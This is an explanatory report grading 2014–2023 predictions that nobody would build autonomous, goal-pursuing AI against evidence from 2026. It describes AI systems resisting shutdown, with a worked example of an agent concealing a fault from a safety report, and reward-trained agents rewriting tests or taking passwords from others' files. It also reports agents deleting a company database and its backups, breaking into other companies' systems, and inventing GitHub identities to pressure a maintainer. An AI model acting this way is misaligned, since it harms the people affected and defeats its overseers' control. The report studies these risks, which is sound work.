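# Skeptics' predictions that no one would build autonomous, goal-pursuing AI, and how they fared by 2026

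## What the skeptics were answering and what they predicted

Between late 2014 and 2023, several well-known scientists and technologists predicted that nobody would build the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that others were warning about, a system that pursues open-ended goals on its own. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, expected machines to become intelligent without becoming autonomous. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, thought dangerous AI was too far off to work on. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no economic motive for building it and doubted that engineers would be careless enough to do so. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed many limited services in place of the single rational agent that most writers had pictured. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote in 2019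 that no one would build a drive to dominate into AI, and in 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said that AI has no goals.

These claims are predictions about what people will do, and they can be right or wrong regardless of whether a machine without goals would be safe. The skeptics were also responding to an argument that had reached a wide public only months before the first of these predictions. In September 2014, Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, introduced readers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book on superintelligence (machine intellect far beyond that of humans) had come out in Britain in July and was just reaching American shops. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose only goal is to make more paper clips ends humanity in the process.

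### The worry

The argument is older than the book. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made it in a ten-minute talk at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009). He defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever the goal and whatever sort of program pursues it. His example was the most harmless machine he could think of, a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play chess if it is unplugged, so it serves its goal better by keeping itself running than by letting someone pull the plug. More computing power would improve its chess, so taking computing power also serves the goal, as does breaking into other machines to copy itself. Unless its designers are very careful, he said, the robot will behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

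Eight years later, Omohundro (2016) recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that members of his audiences had stood up, red in the face, to shout objections to this argument. He noted with some exasperation that his nine-year-old nephew could follow the logic and explain it to friends. One objection was that the argument "only applies to evolved systems". He answered that it applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies and committees. He wanted an engineering discipline for designing safe goals, and did not conclude that people should stop building autonomous systems. He had seen no evidence that designing such goals was extremely hard.

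Bostrom (2012) put the same idea into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A very intelligent machine might aim only to calculate digits of pi. The second is that some intermediate aims help with such a wide range of final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. These aims include staying in existence, keeping the same goals, thinking better, getting better technology and acquiring resources. An aim of this sort is an *instrumental subgoal*, pursued only because it helps to reach another goal.

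Omohundro had called these aims "drives", a word Bostrom disliked because it suggests a psychological tug, like hunger. He pointed out that most people file a tax return every year, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. They file because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with their other aims. A good part of the later dispute depends on this distinction. A *dominance drive* is a built-in want for power over others. The worry applies to any capable system for which power happens to be useful, even if it has no such drive.

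*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) added a reason why trouble might come late and without warning. A system too weak to get its way might hide its plan until it was too strong for anyone to resist, so good behavior before then would be weak evidence that it was safe.

Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades and none has defended its power cord, which is an obvious difficulty for the chess robot example. These programs search only through board positions, which don't include the power cord. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) took Omohundro to be talking about existing AIs. He had invited that reading by telling the Memphis audience that his claim covered all the systems discussed at their conference. But he had also required that the system be sufficiently powerful, with some ability to model the future effects of its actions.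 A program that cannot represent being switched off cannot plan around it. So the argument applies only to a machine that has a goal, can act in the wider world, and knows enough about that world to understand how it could be switched off. The skeptics disputed whether anyone would build such a machine.

### Tools, agents and three kinds of car

Omohundro's definition starts from a system that acts to reach a goal. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky asked why we should assume that anyone would build such a system. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, an organization that evaluates charities, and was reviewing one that worked on AI risk. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* used Google Maps as an example. The software scores many possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another. The program has no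 goal that tricking the driver into taking the first route would advance.

Karnofsky illustrated the difference with two short programs that both start by calculating, from the available data, which action would maximize some quantity. The "tool" then reports that action to the user, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while the "agent" carries it out. He observed that in nearly all existing software, programmers can separate the calculation from the action, and so can choose which second step to write. He thought the tool ought to be "our default picture" of how even a machine far more intelligent than people would work, though he was not highly confident that the two steps can always be separated in an intelligent system. He also thought agents could be dangerous, and put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if the charity built and switched on an agent that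 it had carefully designed to be friendly.

The vocabulary of the whole dispute can hang on his map.

A route planner is a *tool*, an AI system that returns an answer or a plan and leaves every action to a person. A car that drives the route is an *agent*, which chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, using software or machines. The car has a *bounded task*, one with a clear end after which the system stops, because the drive is over once it arrives and parks. A fleet of a thousand such cars, run by one program instructed to make as much profit as possible, is also an agent. But it has an *open-ended goal*, one with no natural stopping point, because no amount of profit would complete it.

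*Autonomy* is how much a system does, and for how long, without a person approving each step. A car that asks before every lane change has little autonomy, and one that asks only for the destination has more. A program that runs a fleet of cars for months without supervision, setting fares, ordering repairs and buying new cars, has a great deal. One common measure of progress in autonomy is the *time horizon*, the length of task an AI completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task.

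The fleet can also illustrate Omohundro's argument with numbers. Suppose the cars will earn $1 million over the next month if they keep running and nothing if the owners shut them down, and there is a 10% chance of a shutdown. Expected profit is $900,000. Now suppose the program could leave a fault out of its safety report, cutting the chance of a shutdown to 4%. Expected profit rises to $960,000. If leaving out the fault costs less than $60,000, a program that ranks its options by expected profit will rank this one above an honest report. Nobody has to build in a fear of death or a liking for power for this to happen, though the program must consider leaving out the fault and predict roughly what would follow.

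Engineers can add a *safeguard term* to a system's objective to penalize harmful ways of reaching the main goal. If the program is penalized $10 million for every fault it conceals, concealment drops to the bottom of its ranking. But somebody has to think of concealment first, or find a general wording that covers it along with everything else nobody thought of. In Omohundro's experience, simple proposals tend to bring back the same behavior in a more complicated form.

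Bounded tasks reduce the problem but don't quite remove it. A parked car has little to gain from more cars. But according to an argument published in Scientific American, a robot told only to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch until the coffee arrives. Bostrom pointed out that even "make 32 paper clips" can become an endless job. A machine that maximizes its expected success could keep recounting the clips, using more resources each time for a smaller gain in certainty, as long as checking carries no penalty and it has nothing better to do. Such a machine would be peculiar, and an engineer could cap the checking, but the length of an instruction doesn't determine whether the goal has an end.

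### How a language model becomes an agent

When Karnofsky wrote and most of the skeptics made their first predictions, few people expected the route the industry eventually took to agents. A language model is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. With only that training, it looks much like a tool, since it takes in text and returns text.

To turn the model into an agent, a developer writes a second, ordinary program around it. This program sends the model a goal and a list of permitted actions, such as searching the web, running a command or sending an email. The model outputs one action, and the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, which picks the next action based on the result. The loop runs until the model outputs that the job is done or the program reaches a set limit. In the fleet example, the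 first pass might find a broken-down car, the second might order a tow truck, and the third might move that car's bookings to another car. Developers can then improve the model at this kind of work by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and training adjusts it toward those that earn a higher score.

Karnofsky was right that a system can calculate what to do without doing it. In this design, a few lines of code determine whether the surrounding program shows the proposed action to a person and waits, or simply carries it out. Anyone with access to the model can write that program, so the choice no longer belongs only to the company that made the model. A forecast that *no one* would build an agent therefore covers far more people than a few laboratories, which the forecasters of 2014 could hardly have known.

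### Four things that "no one will build it" can mean

The skeptics' predictions sound alike and are easy to run together. There are at least four of them.

1. No one will put in a dominance drive. Machines don't evolve, so they will want power over others only if an engineer gives them that want, and no engineer will.
2. No one will want autonomy, or pay for it. Customers want answers and services, and they will keep the decisions for themselves.
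3. No one will give a powerful system an open-ended goal without safeguards. People may well build agents, but nobody competent would tell one to maximize profit and leave it at that.
4. It is too far off to matter. Somebody may build such a thing one day, but so late that work on the problem now is wasted.

The first claim could be true without removing the worry, because the fleet that hides a fault does so without any drive to dominate. If the second is true and nobody builds agents, Omohundro's argument doesn't apply to anything. The second is also the easiest to test with ordinary evidence, such as whether products sell. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern predicted the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that people want to be at their destination, not to receive good advice about the drive. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* maintains that the laboratories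 now make their AIs agentic because it makes business sense.

The third claim accepts that agents will be built and relies on the people in charge of them to be careful. It helps only if safeguards exist and work, and a forecast that people will be careful addresses only whether they exist. Karnofsky had encountered a version of the opposing view, that rival teams would race to build agents in order to gain power, and he didn't deny that this could happen. He wrote that a programmer who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of shortsighted greed, and that the remedy was security measures to stop such people. The fourth claim is about timing and doesn't address what happens when the date arrives.

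### How to grade the forecasts

Few of the forecasters gave a date or a probability, and some spoke more about motives than about products. This makes it easy to judge them unfairly in hindsight. It also makes it easy for a defender to replace a claim that looks wrong with a different one, for example by reinterpreting a prediction that nobody would buy agents as a prediction that nobody would build malicious ones. To avoid both problems, this report judges each forecaster only on their exact words, as of the date they wrote or spoke them, and not on what other skeptics said.

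The four claims would fail under different conditions. The first fails if a developer deliberately builds a system to seek power over others as an end in itself; a system that seeks power as a means to something else doesn't refute it. The second fails if people buy and use, on a large scale, systems that act for long stretches without approval. A hobbyist's experiment would not be enough, because the claim concerns demand. The third is about what no one would do, so one serious case is enough to refute it, but the system has to be powerful in the sense the forecaster meant. If he meant a superintelligence, a reckless experiment with a much weaker machine is evidence about how careful people are but doesn't yet refute the claim. The fourth fails if the system arrives, or starts doing damage, when the forecaster expected it to still be remote.

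Each forecast can receive one of four verdicts. It is *borne out* if events went as its author said and could have gone otherwise. It has *failed* if something its author ruled out has happened. It is *true but no answer to the worry* if its author was right about something the worry doesn't depend on. For example, a skeptic may be right that a company won't program its AI systems to love power, but the worry doesn't depend on anyone doing that. A forecast is *still untested* if the conditions it describes have not come about, which counts neither for nor against it. A prediction about how people will treat a superintelligence, for instance, remains untested while no superintelligence exists.

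## Etzioni, 2014 to 2017: intelligence will come without autonomy

In December 2014, while Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were warning the public about AI, Oren Etzioni wrote an essay to calm people down. He argued that the popular nightmare was mistaken because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". Expecting an AI to pursue its own purposes, he wrote, is "like saying a calculator will start making its own calculations". Both quotations come from extracts in *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*, a post by the University of Washington department where he had been a professor.

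He also thought the technology was weak. The programs of 2014 couldn't read an elementary school textbook or pass a fourth-grade science test. His institute later offered $50,000 for a program that could take an eighth-grade science test. He told Scientific American in *AI Is Not out to Get Us* (2016) that more than 780 teams had worked on it for several months and none had scored above 60%, even on the multiple-choice questions alone.

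### Teenagers, AlphaGo and a computer virus

Etzioni (2017) gave a fuller version of the argument in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, a talk at the Stevens Institute of Technology. He drew a two-by-two table of autonomy and intelligence. He put teenagers drinking on a Saturday night under high autonomy and low intelligence. He put AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol the year before, in the opposite corner, because it plays brilliantly but can't decide to play another game. Computer viruses have no intelligence and do their damage by copying themselves between machines. He considered his seven-year-old, who could cross a street, more autonomous than any AI system.

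If intelligence and autonomy vary independently, progress in one need not bring the other. Bostrom's first thesis is similar, but it concerns goals instead of autonomy. Bostrom was alarmed that a brilliant machine could have any goal, while Etzioni was reassured that one could be built to act only when told to.

Etzioni did worry about autonomy itself. He asked his audience to imagine a weapon that launches itself, flies halfway across the world and kills somebody, and said, "The intelligence is not the problem. It's the autonomy." He wanted an "impregnable" off switch on every AI system, and laws that would stop owners from using "my AI did it" as an excuse. In the 2016 interview he had said that cars without a steering wheel or brake pedal made him uncomfortable, and that he preferred a human driver and an automated system working together. So his optimism depended on people keeping autonomy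 for themselves. He told the Stevens audience that self-driving cars would not band together to take the White House, because "they don't decide where to go", and that autonomy "still remains in our hands".

That last remark describes 2017, and it counts as a forecast only because he offered it as a reason not to worry about the future. He didn't explain why people would keep autonomy in their hands, and he made no claim about what customers want or what companies can sell. The same lecture contains a reason to expect the opposite. Etzioni opposed slowing down AI research because China had announced that it wanted to lead the field by 2030, and he feared powerful AI weapons more in the hands of terrorists and rogue nations than in those of his own country's military. A country or company in such a race has an incentive to let its machines act without waiting for a person.

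"Autonomy" also has two senses here. When Etzioni brought up the calculator, or said that AlphaGo can't choose another game, he meant choosing one's own goals. A virus is autonomous in a second sense, because it spreads without anyone's approval once its author has given it a goal. The self-launching weapon is autonomous in the same way. Omohundro's chess robot has no autonomy in the first sense, since its builder gave it its goal, but it has a good deal in the second, which is the sense that matters for whether it resists being unplugged. The car also has autonomy in the second sense, since it makes every decision about the journey except the destination.

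Etzioni gave a timeframe for one forecast in the lecture. He described machine learning as a process in which people define the categories, label thousands of examples by hand and leave only the "last mile" to an algorithm, and he said there would be more and more of this over the next five or ten years. There was, but the systems that now work as agents are built on language models, which learn mostly by predicting unlabeled text. People didn't have to set up a separate problem for each thing such a model can do.

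### Replies in 2014 and 2016

The essay had drawn responses within days on LessWrong, a forum where many people share Bostrom's worry. In *Etzioni: AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, SeekingEternity (2014) asked what others thought of it. Kawoomba replied that adding one programming loop would turn a tool AI into an agent. Luke_A_Somers wrote that an autonomous AI doesn't need to invent its own final goals, because the will people give it is "perfectly adequate to screw us over". A third commenter, chaosmage, was inclined to agree with them but thought that anyone claiming general intelligence and autonomy can't be separated should give Etzioni a more rigorous argument.

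Kawoomba's remark has held up, since developers turned language models into agents more or less by writing a loop. It proves less than he wanted, though, because a short loop makes an agent easy to build but doesn't determine whether anyone will let it run unsupervised.

The better-known exchange came in autumn 2016, after Etzioni surveyed fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence about when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none of the 80 respondents expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% answered "never". Etzioni called anything past 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded in MIT Technology Review that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

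In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. They pointed out that Bostrom had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would turn out badly for humanity, possibly catastrophically. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was astonished to be counted among the unworried. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, people should ignore climate change too. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

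His critics were plainly right about the survey. Expecting a technology to be more than 25 years away is no evidence that it will be harmless when it arrives. Etzioni's own position was also closer to theirs than his headline suggested. He had just told Scientific American that the existential risks were "decades away if not centuries away", and that on a thousand-year horizon it was "absolutely" possible for AI to spell doom. In his published response, he apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and otherwise said only that "time will tell".

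The exchange covered autonomy in less depth. Dafoe and Russell said that deploying an optimization process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives is dangerous, even if the machine never spontaneously turns malevolent. This answers the calculator comparison, because the danger remains when humans set the goals. But Dafoe and Russell assumed that someone would deploy such a system, which Etzioni's optimism had left in doubt. In 2016 neither side had any figures on what people would delegate to AI.

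### How long a machine can work alone

Most figures on what machines can do on their own come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to a review of its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid people to do software tasks, with a bonus for speed or success, and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gave the same tasks to twelve language models released between 2019 and 2025. The models had no time limit and failed only if they submitted a wrong answer.

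Models fail more often on longer tasks. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it. From this, METR estimates each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3, and it had doubled about every seven months.

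In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR gave newer values of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out that February. The increase from two seconds in 2019 to 12 hours in early 2026 is a factor of 21,600, or a little over 14 doublings in seven years. That is one doubling about every six months, somewhat faster than the original trend.

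These numbers are less exact than they look. METR acknowledges in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. A 12-hour horizon therefore depends on a handful of long tasks. Of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and only four reliably. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which for Opus 4.6 gives a range of about 5 to 28 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried.

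A tenfold gain in time horizon was also much easier from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without the straight-line assumption and found that difficulty for an AI barely rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, came out on November 20, 2026, and reports that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It includes much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, on which models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the time horizon's doubling time at four months. It reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and that METR's staff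 judged none of those evaluations useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven progress where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear.

Real work is also messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's horizon grew between June and October, but far more slowly than the extrapolations predict.

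### What people hand over

Etzioni's forecast was about whether people would let machines work unsupervised, and they may choose not to even if a machine can work alone for a long time. The evidence on this is more mixed, and some of it supports him.

Agents can already work autonomously on software. Working from very precise specifications, they have written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than most people expected, as Cotra writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. Olson (2026) notes in *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem* that trillions of dollars of spending on data centers rest largely on the idea that agents will use most of the new computing power. This spending reflects expected demand more than current demand, since by her figures the use of agents would have to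 grow by 2,000% to 3,000% to justify it.

Consumers have been slower to adopt agents. Meta's Muse, a personal agent that can shop and read its user's email, reached 10 million users in the United States and Canada within about six weeks of its launch, and more than a quarter of them use it daily. Olson reports these figures but isn't very impressed by them, because some users have to supervise the agent, checking that it has read a bill properly or confirming what is in the cart before it buys. One software engineer stopped using it after it told him, unasked, that it couldn't find a certain email in his account. Meta attributed the message, which resembles Etzioni's example of a calculator starting its own calculations, to a bug that had made the model hallucinate.

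Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries over the week of Halloween, but agents arranged only 500 food deliveries and four rides, or fewer than two in a million. Reluctance may not be the only reason consumers have been slow to adopt agents, since Muse, for one, can't get into services from Apple, Amazon or several large banks. Businesses have been cautious too. According to Olson, the research firm Gartner found that fewer than 10% of companies' agent deployments brought a robust return, and that agents work best on very specific jobs such as matching invoices with purchase orders. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia dropped a plan to cut 45 customer-service jobs after its agents led to a surge in calls.

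Jeremy Wacksman, who runs the property site Zillow, expects people to keep drawing such lines. *Zillow CEO's reality check on AI agents* (Bishop, 2026) reports his view that most people won't want an AI agent to do their house hunting, even as they hand off chores like canceling subscriptions. He has reason to hope so, because Zillow makes most of its money when shoppers on its site contact its partner estate agents and its mortgage business. The distinction is still sensible, and it matches Etzioni's, in which the machine does the driving and the person says where to go.

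Not everyone is so careful. OpenClaw, free software that runs an agent through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, became very popular in early 2026. Users gave the agent broad access to their accounts, but many left its control page open to the internet, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly warned that a stranger could read every password and key the agent used.

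The verdict on Etzioni's forecast depends on what he meant by autonomy. If he meant that machines wouldn't come up with their own purposes, nothing in these products contradicts him, but the forecast is *true but no answer to the worry*, because Omohundro's robot doesn't come up with its own purposes either. If he meant that machines would grow intelligent while people kept approving what they do, the forecast has *failed*, first and most clearly in software. The line about the cars has held up best. Most agents in 2026 do bounded tasks that a person has chosen, and exceptions, such as agents told to make money, are still few. His remark that existential risk is decades or centuries away is *still untested*.

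### The deleted database

At Stevens, Etzioni told a story to show how an obedient machine might do harm. In it, he asks his laptop's assistant to reduce his hard drive use. The assistant deletes a dataset that he spent years assembling and never backed up, then every copy of a funding proposal, and reports that it has saved him a lot of space.

Something very similar happened in April 2026. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task at a company, tried to solve it, and ended up deleting the company's database and all its backups. It also describes an agent that got its user into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

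Etzioni had blamed his imaginary deletion on a lack of common sense, which he called one of the hardest things to give a machine. In 2017 that seemed like a reason nobody would trust such an assistant with anything important. Nine years later, a company had trusted one with its database and apparently its backups. The gym case is harder to attribute to stupidity, since canceling someone else's booking is a rather clever way to get a place if nothing else matters. Neither agent needed a purpose of its own, but both had enough freedom to act that a poor choice of method caused someone a loss. This is the second kind of autonomy, the kind a virus has, which Etzioni had identified as the dangerous one.

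### Vercept and bounded autonomy

Etzioni later helped build agents himself, as a co-founder of and early investor in Vercept, a Seattle startup. Its program, Vy, found the buttons on a computer screen much as a person would and carried out instructions such as entering data or organizing files. The company raised $16 million in January 2025 and, according to its chief executive, more than $50 million in all. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was buying Vercept. Etzioni was pleased with the return but otherwise unhappy, and told GeekWire that "we're basically throwing in the towel" (*Anthropic acquires Vercept in early exit*).

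Etzioni had come round to agents out of irritation. In an early 2026 GeekWire interview, *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*, he recalled flipping between browser windows to follow ChatGPT's step-by-step instructions until he asked it, "Do you work for me, or do I work for you?" His experience illustrates well Gwern's claim that people want the job done more than they want advice about it. In 2014 Etzioni had promised exactly this kind of AI, one that left every action to the user, and he found it tiresome to use.

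He doesn't see this as a change of mind. In the same interview, he said agents are "power tools, but still tools working on our behalf", and that they work when given small, specific jobs. An agent may save an hour and a half on one request and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. By this report's definitions, though, Vy was an agent, and calling it a tool gives the word a meaning that includes the autonomy his 2014 essay had excluded.

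His views on danger have moved further. In the summer of 2026, several laboratories disclosed that AIs under evaluation, including the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, had broken into other companies' systems. Etzioni wrote in a GeekWire column that August that nobody should have felt blindsided. His "Murphy's Law of AI", a longer version of which dates from 2018, is that anything AI can do wrong, it will do wrong. He wrote that agents that open accounts and buy computing power are "a short step from spawning copies of themselves", and that none of this requires superintelligence, only a score to pursue and a gap in the AI's containment. Omohundro had made much the same point in Memphis about his chess robot.

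He proposes *bounded autonomy*, which means limiting what an agent can access instead of relying on its goals. The agent chooses how to do a task, but software outside the model, which the model can't control, restricts the actions available to it. He compares this to a household circuit breaker, which trips regardless of what caused the surge. He thinks training a model to behave well isn't enough, because a model that behaves 99.9% of the time still misbehaves a thousand times in every million tasks, and agents now do millions a day. In one test, Anthropic's prompt told a Claude model that it had no internet access when it did. He wrote that a properly bounded system would withhold access instead of telling the agent it had none.

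This is a better answer than the 2017 off switch, because it doesn't depend on a person noticing trouble in time. Etzioni concedes that an AI might try to talk people out of stopping it. A model called Mythos 5 invented several identities on the code-sharing site GitHub to pressure a volunteer into approving malicious code. The volunteer refused, but the UK's AI Security Institute judged that the attempt had nearly succeeded. Etzioni concludes that people need better barriers. He admits that barriers have a drawback, too: the institute had deliberately given its test agents internet access, because that was the only way to find out what they could really do. Companies that buy agents face a similar tradeoff, because an agent with less access can do less of the work they want from it.

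In October 2026 Etzioni debated the physicist Max Tegmark, one of the best-known people warning of AI catastrophe. Etzioni (2026) reports in *Etzioni on AI* that they disagreed about whether the OpenAI breakout was rogue AI or human error, but agreed that companies can't regulate themselves and that an AI should get only the access it needs. His August column points toward human error. If that is right, the error was giving the agents more freedom than anyone had intended, which in 2017 he had counted on people not to do.

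## Ng, 2015 and 2016: dangerous AI is too distant to work on

In February 2015, Andrew Ng told the news site Fusion that dangerous AI was too distant to work on. He was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, and had earlier taught AI at Stanford and helped start Google Brain, Google's deep-learning group. Splinter's *The case against killer robots* preserves the interview, which was about the fears that Musk and Hawking were voicing. Ng said, "I don't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that ..." In a few hundred years, he said, people might have colonized Mars and pollution there might be killing them, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now".

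Ng kept using the Mars comparison. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he told a conference in March 2016 that he didn't object to committees studying killer robots, "but I don't want to be on it". In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, a Quora answer from the same year, he added that "we haven't even landed on the planet yet!" In a Stanford talk that Lynch (2017) reported, he softened the wording to "a little bit like" worrying about Mars.

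Ng told Fusion that he saw no "realistic path" from the software he and his colleagues were writing to software that turns evil. In the Quora answer, he said AI was still so limited because almost all the economic and social value of deep learning came from supervised learning, which needs labeled data, and the supply of that data is finite. He thought evil AI might come "maybe hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands", but added that he didn't know. He concluded that he couldn't see how to work on the problem productively, and he complained on Quora that fear was already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom".

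Ng did not claim that nobody would want agents. In the Fusion interview he gave self-driving cars as an example of useful machine intelligence, and Stanford University (2019) shows him on stage with one of the autonomous helicopters he had worked on. His Mars remark implies only that building a dangerous machine was not yet a realistic prospect.

### Russell's asteroid

Russell gave the best-known reply in 2019. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he argued that when to start worrying depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start working on a solution. He also thought Ng had picked the wrong comparison. Nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies and governments were already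 spending heavily to make AI more capable. A fairer comparison, he wrote, would be a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there.

Russell's second point is the stronger one. Astronomers would know the asteroid's path and could start designing something to deflect it, but Ng complained that he didn't know what to do. In a March 2015 forum thread, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI is short for unfriendly AI), a commenter defended Ng on the ground that he had said only that he didn't know how to work on the problem productively. The commenter thought this was accurate even for someone who had looked into it.

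Still, some early work proved useful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, showed how to train a system on people's judgments of which of two attempts was better. Companies later used the method to make language models follow instructions.

### From labels to results

Ng described the technology of 2015 accurately. In supervised learning, people supply examples with the right answers attached, such as an email marked as spam or an English sentence paired with its Chinese translation. The program guesses, and training compares the guess with the answer and adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the right answer more likely next time. The program's guess on one example doesn't affect which example comes next, so a spam filter, for instance, would not score better by planning ahead.

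The supply of labeled data is also limited. Ng told Fusion that translation programs had been trained on pretty much all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now".

The first big change was to train without labels. In next-word prediction, the program guesses the next word of a text, the guess is compared with the actual word, and the program is adjusted much as before. Because the text already contains the answers, developers can train on a large part of the internet instead of only on what people have had time to label. A program that can continue a repair manual, or an email thread in which someone is trying to get a refund, has learned a good deal about how people reach their goals, and it can write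 out a plan. But training scores only the next-word guesses, not whether the plan would work.

Then developers began to score results. They give the model a task and let it take dozens or hundreds of actions in the kind of loop that turns a language model into an agent. A second program checks the outcome and provides the score for reinforcement learning. Models trained this way to reason at length arrived around the end of 2024. *Agents Ascendant*, an article from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, describes OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as using "agentic loops" to work through a prompt step by step.

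A coding agent that has to fix a bug might earn one point if all the tests pass and nothing otherwise. If it tries the task eight times and passes twice, its average score is 0.25. A simple version of the method weights each attempt by its score minus the average, which is +0.75 for a pass and −0.25 for a failure, and raises or lowers the probability of every action in that attempt accordingly. If the agent tried two fixes that failed before a third succeeded, training makes all of these steps more likely, including carrying on after two failures. If, in a failing attempt, the agent gave up after its first fix and wrote a clear account of what had gone wrong, training makes both giving up and writing the account less likely.

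Persistence can greatly increase an agent's score. If each new fix has an independent 20% chance of working, an agent that stops after one earns 0.2 points on average, and an agent that tries up to ten earns about 0.89. Getting around obstacles can also raise the score. When a missing password blocks the tests, asking for it earns nothing if nobody is there to answer, but finding it in somebody else's files may earn the point. Rewriting the tests so that they always pass also earns the point, unless the developers check for that.

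None of this proves that the agent wants anything. The task ends when the tests pass or time runs out, and training on such tasks needn't produce an open-ended goal. Developers can also reward the agent for stopping to ask, or penalize it for tampering with the tests. Otherwise, the agent earns a higher score for any action that gets past the obstacle.

Ng was therefore right that labeled data wouldn't lead to dangerous agents and that new ideas were needed. He had even identified those ideas. On Quora he called learning from unlabeled data exciting, and at the March 2016 conference, the day after AlphaGo's first win over Lee Sedol, he said that the kind of learning behind AlphaGo was on its way and should be even more powerful. He also wrote that everyone hoped for a breakthrough and "none of us can predict when there will be one". It was sensible to say this about research, but it was a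 poor basis for saying that the danger was centuries away.

### Hundreds of years, or about thirty

Ng's date was an outlier in his field when he gave it. Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts on when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, publishing a short version in 2014 and the full paper, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, in 2016. The median estimates were a 50% chance by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

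Later surveys went to larger groups of machine-learning researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 people who had published at two leading conferences, about a fifth of those invited. It defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a survey from late 2019 in which the even-odds date was 2060, and new respondents held views similar to those of the 2016 group. Among the small group who answered both surveys, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the shift wasn't statistically significant.

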